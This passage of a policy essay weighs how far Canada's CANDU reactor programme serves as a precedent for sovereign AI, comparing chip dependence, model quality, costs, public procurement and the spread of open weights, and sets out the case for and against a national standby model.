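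Leicht himself does not expect governments to pay for the full project. Replying to the essay in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls it the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht's alternative, in *Import Imperatives*, is for countries to sign several separate deals for frontier AI and maintain less advanced models of their own, which would keep running if a foreign supplier cut off access.

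## How far the CANDU precedent carries over to AI

Leicht's fallback, a less advanced national model, resembles CANDU, which probably cost somewhat more to build but ran on fuel that no foreign government could withhold from Canada. A country can repeat this with AI only if chips are enough like uranium, models enough like reactors, and customers enough like Ontario Hydro.

### Published uses of Canada's nuclear history

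No published work seems to compare CANDU with AI in any detail. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early governance of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and safety regulation, but Hatz does not identify a group of works on smaller countries that built their own reactors. Historical studies of sovereign AI have also drawn comparisons with other industries. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), for example, compares sovereign AI with the fight for sovereign oil.

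The closest published argument, Joanne Archibald's *What a Cold War Nuclear Reactor Can Teach us* (OpenCanada, 2026), concerns quantum technology. Archibald writes that the Americans shut Canadian scientists out of their nuclear sites in 1943, and that this accelerated Canada's own work on heavy water and natural uranium. But she advises staying close to allies. When an accident damaged the NRX reactor in 1952, about 150 American naval personnel came to help, and the US Atomic Energy Commission then asked President Eisenhower for money to help Canada rebuild. Archibald wants Canada to lead in a niche of quantum research and share the results.

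The wartime record supports her advice better than it supports her account of 1943. The Montreal team was already working on heavy water, and the breach cut off its supply from Trail until 1944, so the exclusion probably delayed Canada's first reactor. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) also treats CANDU as a legacy of collaboration among wartime allies.

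Natural Resources Canada's June strategy instead credits C. D. Howe, the minister who approved Canada's nuclear project in 1942, with deliberately turning wartime research into a lasting national capability. This makes CANDU sound more planned than it was, since nobody at Chalk River proposed an improved heavy-water reactor until 1948.

None of these works tests CANDU against AI point by point, so the inferences that follow are new except where they name a source.

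### Substitutes for advanced chips

Heavy water removed the need for enriched uranium altogether. Nothing available today does the same for advanced AI chips, although several options reduce the need for them.

One option is to buy different chips. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto in 2016, wants federal data-centre funding and contracts. McIntyre (2026), in *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts*, reports that the company met Canadian officials five times in six months and seems to be pitching itself as a Canadian alternative to Nvidia. But Tenstorrent moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023, so Washington could probably restrict its sales too. Even a fully Canadian designer would need a factory to make its chips. Changing designers is therefore more like buying enrichment from Urenco instead of the US government, because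 it gives the buyer a second seller of the same scarce product.

Smaller models come closer to what heavy water did, because they can run on ordinary computers, which, like natural uranium, are plentiful and hard to control. At four bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits in a good desktop computer, while a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, more than six Nvidia H100s can hold in memory. But a small model cannot do everything a large one can, while a natural-uranium reactor could do the whole job of an enriched-uranium one.

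Foreign open-weight models save a country the cost of training, which needs far more chips than running a model for a limited number of users. Ukraine is building its national language model on Gemma, whose weights Google publishes. In a foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report, a Ukrainian contributor explains the choice by saying "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". But Ukraine still needs chips to run the model and depends on Google for new versions of Gemma.

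Open weights also do little for independence if users run them on foreign machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a survey of founders backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosting companies or on their own hardware. A company using an American host could lose access as quickly as a customer of a closed model.

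CANDU let Canada avoid American enriched uranium, but at first Canada had to import American heavy water. Canada's AI programme has a similar problem. Ottawa gave the Toronto developer Cohere C$240 million to pay for computing at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Shannon (2026), in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, points out that the American company CoreWeave built the centre, so the money ends up with CoreWeave. Software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, also makes it harder to change chips later. Shannon is a committed critic of the data-centre plans, but these criticisms are fair.

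The CANDU precedent holds only in part for AI. A country can replace a foreign AI service with a copy of a model that it runs itself, but it still needs advanced chips to run large models for many people.

### Electricity and model quality

Electricity from Pickering was the same as electricity from a light-water station, so Ontario's customers gave up nothing by using a different reactor. But people who switch to a weaker AI model get a product that makes more mistakes and fails at harder tasks.

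For most work, the difference may be tolerable. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that models "near the front of the pack" are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping. The exceptions it makes are some military uses, where a model that is milliseconds faster than an opponent's may be necessary. Cyber defence is probably another exception, because a hospital's computers can become less secure when attackers obtain a better model, whereas a better reactor in another country has no effect on the hospital's electricity.

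A rough calculation shows how much a model's quality could matter. *Digital Sovereignty is the New Sovereignty* (St-Pierre and Karam, 2026) estimates that Canada's GDP would rise by 2% if AI meaningfully augmented 10% of its work hours, which implies that those hours would become 20% more productive. If the whole country used a Canadian model that delivered only three-quarters of that gain, instead of the best foreign models, GDP would rise by 1.5%. In an economy of about C$3.2 trillion, the difference is worth C$16 billion a year, half of Ottawa's total spending on AECL between 1953 and 2006 in 2025 dollars.

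The same model would be much more attractive as a standby. If Canada lost all foreign models for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, a standby would cut the lost output from C$3.3 billion to C$0.8 billion. These figures are only illustrative. St-Pierre and Karam report that about 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in late 2025, so the gains are still mostly in the future. Users also could not all switch models instantly.

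Ontario did not have to choose between using its own reactors every day and keeping them in reserve. With AI, a country may want to keep a weaker model of its own in reserve and do most of its work on a better foreign one. The country would still need to use its own model for some routine tasks, or the staff who run it would soon be out of practice.

### Decades for reactors, months for models

According to the World Nuclear Association, the second reactor at Bruce first supplied the grid in September 1976. It still does fifty years later, although it stood idle for 17 years and needed a major refurbishment. Canada could therefore spread the cost of developing CANDU over decades of electricity generation. The leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a national developer has to keep paying to stay close to them.

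Chips also need replacing much sooner than heavy water. A CANDU loses about 0.5% of its heavy water a year. If AI computers last five years before they fail or become too inefficient to run, their owner has to replace 20% of them a year. The federal budget of November 2026 proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of Canadian computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). At Leicht's prices, this capacity would cost US$23 billion to US$30 billion to build and equip. If two-thirds of the money went on computers, replacing them would cost roughly US$3 billion to US$4 billion a year, about ten times what enrichment would cost for a light-water fleet as large as Canada's.

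If its supply of new chips were cut off, a data centre could run for a while, much as a CANDU reactor could without new heavy water. But its owner would soon need replacement chips, much as the operator of a reactor that uses enriched uranium would need more fuel.

In CANDU's defence, old technologies can keep improving. Maclean's compares the reactor with the diesel engine and the jet turbine, which engineers have refined for generations. AI developers also reuse methods, data and software from one model to the next, so some of the money spent on a model still has value after a better one replaces it. However, a country benefits only if it keeps its engineers working. CANDU's designers have gone decades without a domestic order, and an AI team without work could fall badly behind in a year or two.

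Fast turnover in AI gives latecomers one advantage that CANDU never had. A utility that bought a light-water reactor in 1970 was committed to it for 40 years or more, but a ministry that buys access to an American model can change suppliers next year, provided its software works with more than one model. A new developer therefore gets more chances to win customers than AECL did, though it can also lose them more easily.

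### Ontario Hydro and today's public buyers

AECL needed a customer willing to buy an unproven reactor. Nuclear Engineering International calls AECL's 1954 partnership with Ontario's public utility the company's "seminal moment".

Other Canadian technologies benefited from a similar arrangement. Perspectives Journal's *Why Does Canada Develop Megaprojects Instead of Innovation Systems?* (2026) describes how Quebec combined its large dams with a public utility, a research institute and purchasing policies that favoured local engineering. The results included advances in long-distance power transmission and early work on the lithium iron phosphate battery.

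Ottawa promises in its AI strategy to make government a "strategic anchor customer", but supporters disagree about what that should mean. An August article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, says that public bodies should buy from Canadian firms "where they win on merit" and that speed of adoption matters more than a product's origin. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but Ontario Hydro did not buy CANDU that way, because the reactor had no track record in the 1950s.

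Federal support for computing is closer to Ontario Hydro's approach. Ottawa helps Canadian companies pay for computing power through a fund it has expanded to C$1 billion. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the fund covers up to 80% of the bill from a Canadian-owned and Canadian-run provider and up to 50% from a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary. In its first phase, the fund paid 67% in both cases.

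At the maximum rates, a customer pays 20% of a Canadian provider's price or 50% of a foreign subsidiary's. The Canadian provider could charge two and a half times as much as the subsidiary and still cost the customer no more. This strongly favours Canadian suppliers, but only until the funding ends. Ontario Hydro, by contrast, could commit to stations for decades because its customers had few other places to buy electricity and it could recover its costs through their bills.

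The definition also leaves out chips, the main chokepoint. A provider qualifies if Canadians own and run it and it keeps data in Canada, even if all its chips are American. By that standard, a Canadian utility running a light-water reactor on American fuel in 1965 would have counted as sovereign.

Public demand created Canada's reactor industry and can still create a Canadian computing industry. The smallest buyers need it most. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) describes AI start-ups that larger companies are crowding out of the market. But no public body in Canada has yet made a commitment to AI comparable to Ontario Hydro's reactor orders. RUSI's commentary proposes that Britain and Canada buy jointly to create a larger market, which would help if the two governments could agree on what they wanted.

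### The cost of CANDU and of a frontier model

Adams's estimate of federal spending on AECL comes to about C$32 billion in 2025 dollars. At the exchange rate in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026), about C$1.40 to the US dollar, the total is about US$23 billion. Ottawa spent this over 54 years, an average of a little over US$400 million a year.

That total leaves out what utilities paid to build the stations, whereas Leicht's US$500 billion for a frontier AI project includes its data centres. A fairer comparison adds construction costs. Darlington cost about C$3,900 per kilowatt, and Canadian prices have risen by about 90% since it was finished. If all 22 commercial reactors had cost that much per kilowatt, the fleet would have cost C$117 billion to build in 2025 dollars. Most of the earlier stations were cheaper, so this estimate is probably too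 high.

| Programme | US$ billions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on AECL | 23 | 54 years |
| Federal spending plus the high estimate for building the fleet | 106 | More than 50 years |
| Building and equipping 500 megawatts of AI data centres | 23–30 | A few years |
| Leicht's frontier project | 500 | 4 years |

Leicht's project would cost almost five times as much as the whole CANDU programme, even on the high estimate of CANDU's cost. It would cost 22 times as much as federal spending on CANDU in total, and about 300 times as much per year. Other estimates of the cost of frontier AI vary widely. St-Pierre and Karam say that developing competitive models takes "the hundred billion dollars" that only the United States and China can raise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a data centre for a training run of 10²⁹ operations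 would cost about US$400 billion to build and operate. It proposes that the United States lead such a project and share the cost with allies, including Canada, but that would leave Canada dependent on Washington.

Leicht proposes that Canada share the cost with the EU and Australia. Canada accounts for about 9% of the three economies combined, so its proportional share would be US$45 billion within four years, twice what Ottawa spent on AECL in half a century. That is possible for a country with an annual GDP of about US$2.3 trillion, but it would be a very large national project.

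Canada is spending on a much smaller scale. In October 2026 the government announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in Cohere. This is less than three years of the government's average spending on AECL. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and commit C$1.7 billion to Canadian computing infrastructure. Ottawa will pay in stages and check the company's progress.

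These conditions are sensible, but they give Ottawa less control than it had over AECL, which it owned outright. Cohere is valued at C$35.7 billion, according to a headline in McIntyre's coverage, so the full investment would buy roughly 4.5% of the company. Nvidia, whose chips Canada depends on, is also investing and will therefore own part of Canada's leading model developer.

Britain's position is similar. A consortium of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that draws about 5 megawatts. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, or 125 to 175 megawatts. The paper concludes that Britain can buy the means to run and test models, but cannot on its own buy "continuity of access to American frontier models". Canada's 500 megawatts could power about three such clusters,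 but only if Ottawa reserved the capacity for training instead of sharing it with the many start-ups and public bodies that also want it.

On cost, CANDU is a reasonable precedent for a national computing system and a capable second-tier model, but a very weak one for a middle power trying to build a frontier model alone.

### Drawings, weights and control

A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep and adapt it whatever the developer later decides, as India did with Canada's reactor drawings.

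The supplier's influence can keep shrinking long after the original transfer. Reevely reports that the American consortium running Canada's national nuclear laboratory is helping develop a fuel for India that could reduce the country's purchases of Canadian uranium (*India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada's nuclear lab is helping*, 2026).

Model weights spread much faster than reactors. India needed years, a trained workforce and its own heavy-water industry to use Canada's drawings, while a country with suitable chips can download a model and run it the same day. But engineers learn less from weights than from drawings. Weights let them copy and adapt a finished model but don't show how to gather the data and train a better one. To gain what India gained, a country would also need its own people with experience training models.

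If Canada or another middle power published an open-weight model, it would help allies become independent, but foreign users could also remove the model's safeguards. Inspectors could count fuel bundles and watch the reactor at Rajasthan, but they would have no practical way to count copies of a model. Canada's experience with CIRUS is a good reason to test a model for dangerous uses before releasing its weights, because export rules written afterwards will not control copies already made.

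### The case for following CANDU

Canada had about 15 million people in 1954, and by 1971 it had a large commercial nuclear station of its own design. It would never have started if it had judged the idea by whether CANDU could outsell Westinghouse's reactors. To be useful, CANDU had to supply Ontario reliably enough, but it did not have to be the best reactor in the world. By the early 1990s, nuclear power produced half the province's electricity.

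India provides the best evidence that independence is worth having. After the cut-off, its American reactors at Tarapur needed a new fuel supplier, but its CANDUs at Rajasthan did not. A country with its own model and data centres would have a similar advantage if Washington suspended access to American models again.

An independent technology can also protect against threats its designers did not foresee. Canada first worried about American coal, and CANDU later protected it against an American monopoly on enrichment. Russia is now the largest supplier, with 43% of the world's enriched uranium, according to a May 2026 article in Policy Options. *The case for an American CANDU nuclear reactor*, an advocacy piece from the communications firm Qorvis, even urges the United States to test CANDU as a second source of nuclear power that does not need enrichment. Nobody knows who will control the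 scarcest part of the AI supply chain in 2050, which is a reason to preserve more than one way of building it.

Public ownership also kept the reactor design in Canada. In AI, by contrast, Canadian research shaped the industry but the biggest developers grew abroad, as Forster (2026) notes in *Canada's place at the AI frontier*. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argues for public AI on similar grounds and asks whether the federal government's C$2 billion for computing will create value in Canada or pass through to American technology companies. AECL is an example of public development of a technology that private firms would probably not have financed by themselves.

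### The case against following CANDU

CANDU is famous partly because it survived, while many countries tried to build their own version of an American technology and failed. Computers are a closer match for AI than reactors are. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computers in weather forecasting, finds that Sweden invested heavily in a national computer industry that could not compete with American companies such as IBM. Japan's weather agency spent its first computer funding on an IBM machine and came closer to matching the American weather bureau. In 1967, Canada's forecasters acquired an IBM computer too, and for both agencies good forecasts mattered more than where the computer came from.

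Canada's reactor programme also started with advantages that a middle power entering AI today may not have. Wartime allies had brought it scientists, heavy water and a research reactor, and the market was still open because nobody had yet run a large nuclear power station. American AI companies already have customers, chips and revenue on a vast scale. Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* quotes a sceptic named Harrison, who says federal funding is too small even as seed capital and compares it with a single Anthropic funding round of $85 billion.

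Despite its advantages, CANDU was an expensive way to avoid buying enrichment. European countries kept light-water reactors and gained their independence more cheaply by building enrichment plants together. The equivalent for AI would be to buy from several suppliers and share the cost of backup capacity rather than develop a separate national technology.

A national champion can also come to depend permanently on public money. In nuclear-news' *CANDU's nuclear reactor business is unsupportable without overseas sales* (2026), Gordon Edwards, a longtime critic of the industry, counts no domestic CANDU sales since 1979 and only six abroad, or about one every eight years. He leaves out refurbishment, which has kept much of the industry busy, but he is right that reactor sales alone could not have supported it. An AI company would have no comparable refurbishment business to support it. Harrison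 adds that some of the loudest supporters of sovereign AI are companies hoping for government contracts or subsidies.

### Which premises decide the question

The value of a standby model depends largely on how long a cut-off might last. Using St-Pierre and Karam's figure for the gains from AI, a standby that preserved three-quarters of them would save Canada C$2.5 billion in a 19-day interruption and C$48 billion in a year-long one. A standby costing C$1 billion a year would therefore break even if Canada lost all foreign models for 19 days every two and a half years, or for a full year every 48 years. The brief June suspension is weak evidence of frequent large losses. But a long dispute with Washington every half-century or so is plausible, given how often Canada has quarrelled with the United States in the past two years.

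How far the precedent carries over depends just as much on the value of a second-tier model. If most public services need only an adequate model, CANDU is a good precedent, because a country can accept lower quality and still run those services. Leicht argues that a national substitute will not protect anyone if economic or military competition rewards only the best model. RUSI's distinction between ordinary and military uses is the most convincing answer so far. It supports domestic models for hospitals, tax offices and power grids, but the case for using them in the armed forces is much weaker.

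Access to chips may matter more than either. A Canadian model would protect Canada well if Washington restricted models but kept selling chips, as it did in June. If Washington restricted both, Canada would have until its machines wore out to find other suppliers. Stockpiling chips would therefore do more for Canada's independence than replacing an American cloud company with a Canadian one that uses the same chips.

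A Canadian AI system would also need regular customers. Ontario Hydro's orders made CANDU possible, and the industry struggled once those orders stopped. A June 2026 article in Policy Options proposes judging AI spending by whether a hospital, tax agency or cyber-defence unit could keep operating under stress. It calls a costly, underused computing cluster "a technology showcase". Public bodies that used a Canadian system for part of their normal work would give its developer steady income and find its faults before an emergency. Without that commitment, the system will probably be out of date by the time they need it.
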